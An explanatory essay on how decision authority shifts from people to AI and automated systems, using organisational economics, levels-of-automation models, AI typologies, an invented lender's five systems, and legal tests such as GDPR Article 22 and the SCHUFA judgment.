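# Where AI systems take over decisions from people, and what rules each type of system needs

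## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people would otherwise make, such as whether to grant a loan, whom to interview or how much stock to order. The software can be a short list of fixed rules or an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans and carries out a whole task. Either way, some decision authority, the power to settle what will be done in a case, passes to the machine. People hold this authority formally when a law or an employer gives it to them, or in practice when others go along with whatever they propose. A machine can acquire it in practice without anyone formally granting it.

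### The five steps of a decision

Most decisions in an organisation have several parts, and often different people do them. Somebody gathers information, somebody analyses it, somebody chooses, somebody acts on the choice, and later somebody reviews the result. Scholars of organisations cut the sequence in slightly different places. The management theorist Mintzberg, in *The Structuring of Organizations*, uses a scheme of Paterson's that runs from collecting information through advice, choice and authorisation to execution, and stops there. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, ask why firms survive when the people who run them do not own them, and count four steps: initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring. Their last step is the review that Paterson's scheme lacks. (Researchers who study automation have a four-stage model of their own.)

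A machine can take over any one of the five and leave the rest to people. A data feed can collect a borrower's repayment history for a clerk who does everything else by hand. A payment system can send out money that a committee approved. An audit program can check last month's cases and flag the unusual ones, even if people decided them all without software.

Mintzberg argues that controlling a decision takes more than making the choice. Whoever controls the incoming information picks which factors will count, and heavy enough filtering amounts to making the choice. Advisers also steer the choice (Mintzberg's examples are Richelieu and Rasputin), and whoever carries it out can change it. On this account, someone who controls only the choosing has the least power a person can have and still count as the decision-maker. An employee is in this position when software does the other four steps.

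*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system begins to exercise authority well before any final decision, when it represents need as a predicted cost or merit as a score. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues treat the interpretation of incoming data as a form of delegated authority in its own right. A system that decides which dips in demand count as anomalies partly determines what the planners will look at.

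Fama and Jensen argue that when decision-makers bear little of the financial consequences of their decisions, the organisations that survive separate proposing and carrying out decisions from approving and monitoring them. A machine bears no financial consequences, so the argument seems to apply even more strongly to a system that proposes, approves, executes and checks its own work. This is an inference, since Fama and Jensen wrote about corporations, partnerships, mutuals and nonprofits.

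However, something can influence a decision without controlling it. A weather forecast influences a harbour master, who is still free to ignore it. An economic model from 1997 describes fairly exactly when influence becomes control.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their model has a superior, who holds the right to decide, and a subordinate, who makes proposals. Several projects are on the table and at first they all look alike, though at least one would do serious harm. The superior can investigate, and learns what every project is worth with probability *E*. The subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed superior simply picks her own favourite. An uninformed superior who receives a proposal can pick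 at random and risk the harmful project, do nothing, or sign. Since the two parties' interests overlap at least a little, a proposal from someone who has looked into the matter is worth more on average than nothing, and she signs. Her expected payoff is

*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite project, *α* (above 0 and at most 1) is the fraction of that value she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of investigating. The middle term is the rubber stamp. With probability (1 − *E*)·*e* the subordinate settles the matter, while formal authority stays exactly where it was.

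An official and a software system can have the same relationship, with the official as the superior who signs every approval and the software as the subordinate. If the official fully understands one file in five and the software makes a useful recommendation in nine out of ten, the official's own judgement decides 20 per cent of the files. The software's recommendations decide nine-tenths of the rest, or 72 per cent of the total. In the other 8 per cent, neither provides grounds to act.

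The official need not be lazy for this to happen. Signing is the best the official can do in ignorance, so a reminder to take responsibility changes nothing unless it also changes how much the official finds out. The model gives reasons to expect the official to find out less over time. The superior investigates until the benefit of a little more effort no longer exceeds the burden of making it. That benefit is proportional to (1 − *αe*)*B*, so it shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or more like-minded. A superior with many subordinates also investigates less because she has less attention for each, and when time is short and trust is high enough, she signs without looking at all. An official with a long queue, a deadline and software that is usually right faces all of these pressures at once.

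According to Aghion and Tirole, an uninformed superior still has one means of control when her subordinate holds evidence that anyone can verify: she can refuse to sign until she has seen enough to rule out the harmful projects. For an official, this would mean asking for the payslip or inspection record behind a recommendation, since a confidence score alone would not be enough. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar condition for meaningful human approval. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice.

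The obvious way for an outsider to tell whether the official has kept real authority is to count how often the official overrules the software. Aghion and Tirole suggest this measure for human subordinates, but warn that people stop making proposals they expect to be overruled. The same count can also have different explanations. An official who overrules one recommendation in a hundred may have checked them all and agreed with 99, may have deliberately let small matters go while watching the large ones (which is different from rubber-stamping in their model), or may have checked nothing.

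Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rework the model for a person and an AI system that serve the same employer. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability *q*, without effort. The person has to work to find anything out, and works less when the AI is a good fallback. In the simplest version, when the person holds the right to decide, their chance of becoming informed is 1 − *βq*, where *β* measures how far the AI's pick also suits them. If *β* = 0.8 and the AI is mediocre (*q* = 0.5), the person decides 60 per cent of cases on their own findings and 20 per cent on the AI's recommendation. With a good AI (*q* = 0.9), the figures are 28 and 65 per cent, even though the person still holds the right to decide. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer who needs the person's effort may sometimes do better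 with a weaker AI than the best one available. These results follow from assumed preferences, and the paper contains no measurements of real reviewers.

There is a little evidence from workplaces. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers who use decision software. A recruiting director told them that once the system has made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." The director still has the right to choose, but now feels a need to justify departing from the recommendation. That pressure can lead to rubber-stamping. The 1997 model does not depend on this mechanism but could easily include it.

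### Authority, capability and autonomy

People often confuse a system's authority with its capability or its autonomy. Capability is what the system could do if someone let it, and autonomy is how long it runs without intervention.

*ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. A robot that can run a warehouse unaided does not thereby gain permission to work as freely in a care home. The ranking can even reverse: under the scheme in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an organisation may keep a highly capable system on a short lead and give a weaker one more freedom within a narrow scope. A concrete pair of cases comes from *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of software that keeps computer services running. One kind of system investigates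 faults and selects its own diagnostic queries, but has only read access. Another kind has no general ability to diagnose anything, yet can execute a single recovery action that engineers approved in advance. The second kind has more authority over the service. (The survey calls this "autonomy", so the vocabulary in this field needs some care.)

Autonomy, in the sense of running unattended, is a separate matter. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes it as a design decision. Developers can make a very capable agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or a payment account) consult its user before every step. They can also let an agent whose only tool is a calculator run in the background all day, which makes it highly autonomous even though it can affect almost nothing.

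Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives evidence that an agent's autonomy depends on more than its capability. The company's programming agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. If capability alone had driven this growth, one would expect jumps at each new model release, but the increase was smooth. Users' habits probably played a part. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. Anthropic concludes that people were giving models less autonomy than the models could handle.

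Those numbers describe one product in one winter, and how long an agent runs is a poor measure of its authority. An agent can make a final decision in an instant by sending a payment, but it can edit code for 45 minutes without making one if a programmer reads the result before using it.

### One lender, five systems

An invented lender can illustrate the different ways authority passes from people to machines. It offers personal credit lines, employs case officers, and uses five kinds of software. Each kind has a transfer point, the step at which the machine's output replaces a person's judgement in deciding the outcome.

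A fixed rule rejects incomplete applications, so if the payslip box is empty, the system sends a refusal within a minute. The rule has almost no capability, but it has complete authority over the applications it rejects, because the system decides and sends the refusal in one step, without an officer seeing the file. The transfer point, where the decision passes from the officer to the rule, is the failed check.

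Credit limits come from an optimiser, software that searches for the option scoring highest on a stated objective within stated constraints. Here it looks for the set of credit limits with the highest expected profit that keeps total expected losses under a cap. The transfer point is when the lender loads the results into customers' accounts. An officer could in principle stop any one of these limits, but all customers share the cap, so each limit depends on everyone else's. Nothing in a single customer's file would show whether that customer's limit is right, which almost guarantees that the officer is the uninformed superior of the 1997 model.

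A prediction model scores default risk, the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. The score is part of the analysis step and doesn't by itself determine whether an applicant gets a loan. If the lender then sets a threshold so that the system declines everyone above 12 per cent, the system is making those decisions, even though the model hasn't changed. Without a threshold, it is harder to tell when the decision has passed from the loan officers to the system, because that depends on whether officers who see the score have the time and information to disagree with it.

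The text generator can take over a decision, even though it looks the most harmless of the five. It turns a forty-page file into a half-page case summary, which an officer uses to decide on a loan. Suppose the summary mentions a bankruptcy but leaves out the medical bills that caused it. The bills are in the file, but an officer who works only from the summary will refuse the loan and sincerely believe that the judgement was their own. In that case the transfer point is in the gathering of information, where few people would think to look for it.

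Finally, an agent handles an application from start to finish. It requests documents, queries the credit bureau, works out an offer, sends it and releases the money. The decision doesn't pass to the agent at any single point, because each action settles something as it happens, and people only review what the agent has done. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which a subordinate goes ahead without approval and a superior can stop the project later at a cost. The superior steps in only when the loss is larger than the cost of undoing the project. For the lender, this means leaving small bad loans in place. Requiring an officer's approval before the money is released would, at least formally, return the final decision to a person, but the officer would still rely on a file the agent had assembled.

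### Who gains what the case officer loses

When an AI system takes over an officer's decisions, much of the officer's authority passes to other people. Mintzberg described this pattern long before such systems existed. When an organisation coordinates work by standardising it, power moves from the workers and their immediate managers, whose supervision the standards replace, to the analysts who design the standards. Because only a few people gain power, the organisation becomes more centralised.

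At the lender, the person who wrote the completeness rule has in effect decided every incomplete application in advance. Whoever chose expected profit as the optimiser's objective and capped losses has more say over credit limits than all the officers together. A committee that lowers the threshold from 12 to 10 per cent refuses a whole band of applicants at once, without meeting any of them. If a vendor trained the risk model or wrote the text generator's standing instructions, that vendor holds part of the lender's authority. The people who maintain a system also gain power. Mintzberg cites Crozier's study of tobacco factories, where mechanics had considerable power over the shop floor because nobody else could deal with a stopped machine, and supervisors usually lost their fights with them.

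People may still have to answer for a decision after a machine takes it over. Five of the workers Lee and colleagues interviewed were bankers and loan officers in branches where an automated underwriting system approved or denied each loan. The sample is small, but these staff had to explain the results to customers even though they had not set the system's rule, objective or threshold. One described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied, and could offer only an apology. Two branch managers recalled bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. They believed from experience that the system had missed something in these cases, but they had little means of recording the exception.

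## Ways of sorting AI systems and what each one shows

The lender's five systems differ in what they produce and in how much each can do before it needs an officer. Engineers were ranking machines by how much they leave to a person decades before text generators existed. Governments and companies have since drawn up their own classifications, mainly to settle which systems their AI rules cover. These mostly sort systems by features such as the harm they could do or how they work internally, rather than by their authority.

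### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known ranking, which has ten levels, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people remotely control undersea vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Later writers usually quote the wording in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The levels are paraphrased below.

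| Level | What the computer does | What it leaves to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking up the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | Vetoing |
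| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Hearing about it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Perhaps hearing about it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4 the person chooses. At level 5 the computer chooses and the person approves or refuses its choice. At level 6 the person can only stop it. Levels 5 and 6 have opposite results when the person does nothing. If a loan officer is out sick, a level-5 system leaves the day's loans waiting and a level-6 system pays them out. Unlike the person at level 6, the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model had to sign. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what the person finds out afterwards, which may help with the next decision but comes too late to change this one.

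These levels describe formal authority, but real authority can pass to the computer at a lower level. At level 3 the computer has already discarded most of the options, and Mintzberg thought such filtering could amount to making the choice. At level 4, the recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed could ignore a suggestion but was under pressure to defend doing so.

### Four stages, each with its own level

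A single number is a poor measure of automation when a machine does one part of a job alone and leaves another part entirely to people. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the job into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. The stages correspond to gathering, analysing, choosing and acting in the five steps of a decision. The fifth step, reviewing, is missing, probably because the model describes an operator's work, and someone else in the organisation usually does the reviewing.

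The typology of AI that New York City (2025) published for its agencies includes two versions of a traffic camera. Both detect moving vehicles in a video and compute their speeds. The second version also determines who was speeding and issues the tickets. With the first, a police officer might read the speeds and write the tickets by hand.

| Stage | Camera that reports speeds | Camera that issues tickets |
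|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: software picks out the vehicles | High |
| Information analysis | High: software computes their speeds | High |
| Decision selection | Low: the officer decides whom to ticket | High: software compares speed with the limit |
| Action implementation | Low: the officer writes the ticket | High: software issues it |

No single level describes the simpler camera. An average would be near level 5, where a person approves the machine's choice, but this camera's software makes no choice. It compiles a list of vehicles and speeds, and the officer chooses whom to fine from that list. In an intermediate design, the software would draft each ticket and the officer would sign it. Decision selection would then be at level 5, and the first two stages would stay the same.

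Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers. They judge a proposed design mainly by its effect on the operator's performance, and then by how reliable the automation is and what harm its decisions and actions could cause. They also warn that automation changes a person's work as well as taking some of it away, and can create new demands for coordination.

### Objections to the levels

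Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the single scale because it implies that more automation always means less human control. A surgical robot is highly automated, yet it lets the surgeon make more precise cuts than an unaided hand could. Shneiderman proposes separate axes for automation and human control. On these axes, an airbag is high only in automation, riding a bicycle is high only in human control, and a mousetrap is low in both.

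The four-stage model can describe much of this. The surgeon chooses the cut and the robot helps to make it, so automation is low for decision selection and high for implementation. Shneiderman grants that the stages refine the discussion but thinks they still present full automation as the goal. For one decision at one stage, however, the trade-off between automation and human control seems real, because a ticket either needs an officer's approval before it goes out or doesn't.

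Interlocks, which Shneiderman recommends to prevent dangerous human mistakes, are harder to place on the scale. For example, a pilot can engage a jet's reverse thrusters only once a sensor in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground. The person chooses and acts, but the machine can block the action, and none of the ten levels describes that arrangement. Office software that blocks any loan above a fixed amount, whatever the loan officer thinks, would be similar.

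Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, computer scientists who study joint work between people and robots, object to dividing up a task at all. They think the person and the machine depend on each other throughout, so a designer should ask what each needs from the other before asking who does what. Shneiderman approvingly quotes a warning by Bradshaw and co-authors about "myths of autonomy", but disagrees with Johnson that a computer can be a teammate. Shneiderman's position seems safer for questions of authority, because calling software a teammate makes it less clear which person has to answer for the result.

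Jamieson and Skraaning make a more practical complaint in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that the levels don't predict much. Researchers had hoped that designers could look up how a given level would affect an operator's performance and workload. Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of simulator studies of complex industrial work, in which models based on levels were of little use, and point out that most of the experiments supporting these models tested students on laboratory tasks. They also report that several airlines wrote fixed levels into their policies and then removed them, because pilots combine the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle in ways that don't form a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a software architect from the oil-services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found the levels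 useful, and nobody said yes.

Jamieson and Skraaning also found no useful guidance, when planning for highly automated nuclear plants, on which crew member should deal with the automation or whether the others should be able to follow the exchange. The ten levels are defined for a single human. At the lender, the officer who approves a loan, the committee that sets the threshold and the vendor that trained the model all have some control, and "level 5" describes only the officer's share.

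David Kaber, whose paper Jamieson and Skraaning were answering, defends the levels. He accepts that the experiments conflict but finds the levels useful, and would rather refine them than discard them with no replacement ready. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the model can meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a simulator study by Jamieson and Skraaning had not tested the theory properly. Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

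That dispute is about predicting how well people will perform. One can find out whether a payment goes through when nobody objects by looking at how the system works, without a theory of performance. The levels seem sound for this limited purpose, as long as one applies them to a single decision at a time. Sheridan apparently never expected them to be used for much more. Shneiderman quotes him as saying in 2000 that the published levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected".

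### The Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix

A company or regulator writing rules for AI must decide which systems the rules apply to, and the ten levels don't help much with that. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing ways of deciding this in *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* and found three basic designs. They judge each by whether it fits its purpose, how simple it is to apply, and whether it will stay valid as the technology changes.

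A Switch is a yes-or-no test of whether something counts as AI. Mökander and colleagues give the example of a definition from the IEEE, an engineers' association, which requires that a system can make decisions by independent inference and adapt to its context. Such a test is easy to remember, but it can leave out systems with a great deal of authority. New York City also uses a Switch, which counts software as AI if it builds its own model from data but not if it follows a fixed procedure. The city's definition would therefore exclude the lender's completeness rule, which refuses people without anyone looking at their files, but could include a chatbot that tells visitors about opening hours.

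A Ladder ranks uses of AI by the harm they could do and requires more precautions for those that could do more. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed a Ladder with five levels in 2018, from no regulation to a complete ban, and the EU's AI Act also sorts systems by risk. Mökander and colleagues like the Ladder because it doesn't depend on any particular technology, but they note that a manager who fears for a project has a reason to rate its risk low.

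An AI system can easily have little authority but high risk, or the reverse. Software that picks the next song acts alone and belongs near the bottom of a risk ladder, while software that suggests a diagnosis belongs near the top even if the doctor makes every decision. If a lender starts using its default score to refuse loans automatically, the worst that can happen to an applicant is still a wrongly refused loan, so the system could easily stay on the same rung even though loan officers no longer make the decision.

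A Matrix describes each system along several dimensions at once. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published one in 2022. Mökander and colleagues summarise it as covering the context of use, the data, the model, and the task and output. Authority is recorded under "action autonomy level", but this is one of many entries, such as whether the input data are structured and whether the user is an expert. A reader of the completed form would have to know already that this entry matters. Mökander and colleagues add that a Matrix takes a lot of staff time to fill in and that its categories become outdated quickly.

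New York City follows its Switch with a Matrix of six facets: the stakeholders, the purpose, the computation (what kind of data goes in and comes out), the infrastructure, how the operator gets access to the system, and autonomy. The city took the autonomy facet from the OECD framework and gave it four values. These line up surprisingly well with the ten levels, but in effect keep only the boundaries at which a person's role changes. With an "informative" system, the operator is free to use or disregard the output, as at levels 2 to 4. A "supervised" system needs permission to act, as at level 5, and a "monitored" one acts unless the operator overrides it, as at level 6. "Fully autonomous" covers level 7 and above.

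New York City's own worked examples show how much still depends on the person filling in the form. One system turns supervisors' written reports into ratings of customer service staff. The rating alone determines merit raises, and neither the staff nor the agency can dispute it. The city classes the system as fully autonomous, yet gives its purpose as "information presentation". Another system estimates the risk that a client will reoffend and flags the highest-risk tenth of clients to a case manager as eligible for additional services. The city calls this system informative, which is correct if the case manager can also get the services for a client just below the cut-off. If not, the cut-off determines who is eligible and the case manager passes on the result.

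### A typology for public administration

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, think that existing schemes group AI systems in ways that don't suit the study of government. They would separate two systems only if the technical difference between them matters for a public value, such as accountability or the duty to give reasons. They reject risk tiers because one tier can include both a predictive policing model and a hospital triage assistant. They reject purely technical schemes for the opposite reason, because these separate systems whose differences hardly matter to a public servant, such as random forests and support vector machines (two common statistical methods). They also reject sorting by a system's role in the decision, because a system that "suggests" might produce one risk score or several paragraphs of argument.

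Their own typology has five classes. Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote. Glass-box systems learn their rules from data, and experts can still inspect those rules, as with the model that scores child-welfare cases in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Black-box systems also learn from data, but even experts can't meaningfully inspect what they learned. General-purpose systems are black boxes that a developer, usually an outside company, trains broadly and that users then adapt to particular tasks. Agentic systems, which are mostly general-purpose models with added tools, pursue goals through a series of actions.

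What an agency can do depends on the type of system. An agency can audit a glass-box model by reading its coefficients, but it can only test a black-box model from the outside. With a general-purpose model, it often has no control over the training either. If the system is an agent, people may no longer be able to check each output before it takes effect, so Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight has to move to monitoring the system while it runs.

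Rystrøm and colleagues coded 91 highly cited papers from 2019 to 2025 on AI in government to see whether researchers observe these distinctions. Fifty-five per cent of the papers described the system in too little detail to place it in any of the five classes. About 31 per cent justified the research by discussing a different kind of system from the one they studied, for instance by opening with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examining a rule-based calculator. Forty-one per cent drew at least one conclusion that was too general for the system they studied. Black-box systems were the most common subject, with 19 papers, while 11 papers covered general-purpose systems and none covered agents.

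These rates depend partly on how the papers were coded. A single mismatched claim was enough to flag a paper, and the coders had devised the typology themselves. But a second coder rechecked each flagged claim and could only remove flags, which eliminated 20 of 148 and would tend to make the final figures too low. Selecting papers by citations also favors older ones, so agents are absent partly because they are new. Even allowing generously for all this, a finding about how officials respond to "AI" is often a finding about risk scores, and it may not hold for an official who reads a fluent summary or supervises an agent.

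The typology is less useful for showing who or what has authority over a decision, which it wasn't built to do. A simple statistical model that cuts off benefits automatically and an identical one whose scores nobody reads are both glass-box systems. Only the agentic class depends on what a system can do in the world. New York City's typology takes nearly the opposite approach, recording who acts on the output and deliberately leaving out the model's internal structure, so it doesn't distinguish glass-box systems from black-box ones.

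### Where the five types fit

The five types at the lender (fixed rules, optimisation, prediction, content generation and autonomous execution) don't match any of these schemes exactly. The table shows the nearest equivalents.

| Type | What defines it | Class in Rystrøm and colleagues | Computation in New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule automation | People wrote the rules | Hand-coded | None, since the city doesn't count it as AI |
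| Optimisation | Output: the best-scoring option | None of its own; hand-coded if people wrote the whole procedure | Often matching, if the system learns from data |
| Prediction | Output: an estimate | Usually glass-box or black-box | Scoring, classification or forecasting |
| Content generation | Output: text, images, audio, video or code | Usually general-purpose | Usually data transformation |
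| Autonomous execution | Power to act | Agentic | None of its own; the autonomy facet covers it |

Three of the types are defined by their output, which is an option, an estimate or a piece of content. These outputs have no effect until a person or another piece of software acts on them. The definition of autonomous execution, by contrast, includes the power to act. Fixed-rule automation is defined by where its rules came from, and those rules may be used either to refuse an application or only to show a warning on an officer's screen.

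Because the definitions cover different aspects of a system, one product can belong to several types. New York City divides a chatbot that answers questions from a set of reference documents into four components. The first turns the question into numbers, the second ranks the documents by their similarity to the question, the third combines the best matches with the question, and the fourth, a language model, writes the reply. The city classifies these components as three different kinds of computation and then has to pick one for the whole chatbot.

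A single model can also change type without retraining. A language model that summarises a loan file is generating content. If an officer asks it for the probability that the borrower will default, the answer is a prediction, even though the model produces it in the same way as the summary. If the lender connects the model to the payment system and instructs it to handle the application, the model becomes an agent. The lender's agent may check an application for completeness, call the risk model, run the optimiser to calculate an offer and write the letter, all before it sends any money. If the lender classifies this system only as an agent and reviews only its payments, nobody may ever check the 12 per cent threshold inside it, even though most refusals happen at that threshold, before the payment stage.

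## How the law tells whether a machine has made the decision

Laws on automated decisions mostly apply regardless of the type of system. The best known, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), can apply to the lender's completeness rule, its risk model or its agent, because it depends on how much a person contributed to the outcome. Britain, California and Colorado have other tests, as does the EU's AI Act. These tests produce different results in the common case of a clerk who approves nearly everything the software recommends.

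### Article 22 of the GDPR

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the rule to a French law of 1978 that barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive turned this ban into a general right, which the GDPR has included since 2018.

Article 22 covers a decision about a person only if the decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the lender's refusals qualify. Choosing which advertisement to show someone usually doesn't have a significant enough effect to qualify.

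Most arguments are about the word "solely". In guidelines of 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, rejected a literal reading, which would let a firm escape the rule by having somebody press a button. It said that human involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewer must have some real authority as well as formal authority. The guidelines don't bind the courts, although the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed them in 2018.

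A firm may still make solely automated decisions under one of three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it, with suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. These decisions can be based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Other articles require the firm to disclose that it decides automatically and to give meaningful information about the logic behind its decisions.

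Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. The Working Party read this as a prohibition, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice agreed. A lender therefore needs an exception before it sends its first automated refusal. If people had to invoke the right, as the wording could also mean, the lender could automate its refusals until somebody objected. Rijo connects the article with a fine of 825 million euros on Uber.

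### When the score is the decision

That 2023 judgment, in case C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA uses people's records to estimate how likely they are to repay, and sells the estimates to banks and other firms. An applicant with a bad SCHUFA score failed to get a loan, and asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld how it weighted the data, calling this a trade secret. It also argued that Article 22 didn't apply to it, because it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

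The Court rejected this argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could decline to explain the score by saying it had made no decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The applicant would then be unable to get the explanation they had a right to.

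For the invented lender, the transfer point can therefore be at a different company from the one that signs the refusal. A bureau can settle an application when it computes the score, even though it never sees the application or knows how much the applicant wants to borrow. The reasoning could plausibly extend beyond credit. If an employer interviews only the ten applicants whom a vendor's software ranks highest, the employer is drawing strongly on the ranking, and the vendor may be making the decision.

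The Court gave no figure for "strongly". A bank that "almost always" refuses low scorers is an easy case, but one that refuses seven in ten of them after looking at their payslips would be a harder one. The Court also left the German court to determine whether national law authorised the scoring, which would bring it under the second exception.

### Other tests

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Rijo dates the change from 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The definition is close to how EU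 regulators already interpreted "solely", but in the UK it is now part of the statute.

The consequences are very different, however, because a British firm may generally make significant decisions automatically without showing that a contract requires it or that the person consented. Under Article 22C, the firm must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, get human intervention and contest it. Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful involvement, so a minister could in principle decide whether a whole class of reviewers qualifies.

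California's privacy regulator finished its rules in 2025, and the duties on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide without human involvement, and the rules define involvement by what the reviewer does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision. If a business uses technology that falls under this definition for significant decisions, it has to notify people in advance and explain the decision on request. It must also let them opt out, or in some cases appeal to a person who can overturn the result. (Federal financial-privacy law takes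 much of a real lender's data outside California's rules, so the lender serves here only to compare the tests.)

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 has a much wider test. It covers systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. An AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome, which is true of almost any score that a person reads before deciding. The legislature postponed the act to the end of June 2026 while the state worked on a replacement, so the 2024 wording is useful for comparison but may not describe a Colorado lender's present duties.

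The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products. Its Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including evaluating people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. Software that sorts loan documents by date would probably qualify. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however little it influences the decision. A credit score is a profile, so the exemption doesn't cover a lender's risk model.

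Those duties were due to start in August 2026 for most of the listed uses, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The rules for systems in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German commission on workplace-safety standards. Until the duties start, Article 22 is the more important of the two for an EU lender.

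### One clerk under each test

Suppose the lender puts a clerk between the risk model and the customer. The model scores each applicant, and other software compares the score with the 12 per cent threshold and shows the clerk "approve" or "decline". The clerk gets 240 files a day, which leaves two minutes for each, and signs 238 of them as recommended. The clerk can open the full file, about forty pages, with one click. The staff handbook allows the clerk to overrule any recommendation.

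On paper, a person with full authority makes every decision. Under Article 22, a regulator would probably still consider the clerk's involvement token, because two minutes for forty pages is three seconds a page. The review time is better evidence of this than the 238 signatures, since a clerk who checked carefully could also have signed 238 times.

The guidelines also don't resolve the difficulty that Article 22 applies to individual decisions, while most of the evidence concerns the arrangement as a whole. The official in the earlier example fully understood one file in five and signed the software's recommendation in another 72 per cent. Of these two groups of applicants, only the first had a human decision, but their refusal letters look the same and the official may not remember which files were which. A regulator can do little more than judge the working conditions and treat all the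 decisions alike.

If the lender buys its scores from an outside bureau, the clerk's habits also affect the bureau's legal position. A clerk who declines nearly everyone with a low score is good evidence that the lender draws strongly on it. The bureau could have one customer whose clerks follow the score every time and another whose officers give it little weight. It would then be making automated decisions about the first customer's applicants and only supplying information about the second's, and it may have no way of seeing the difference. The judgment matters less when the lender builds the score itself, because the same company both produces the score and refuses the applicant.

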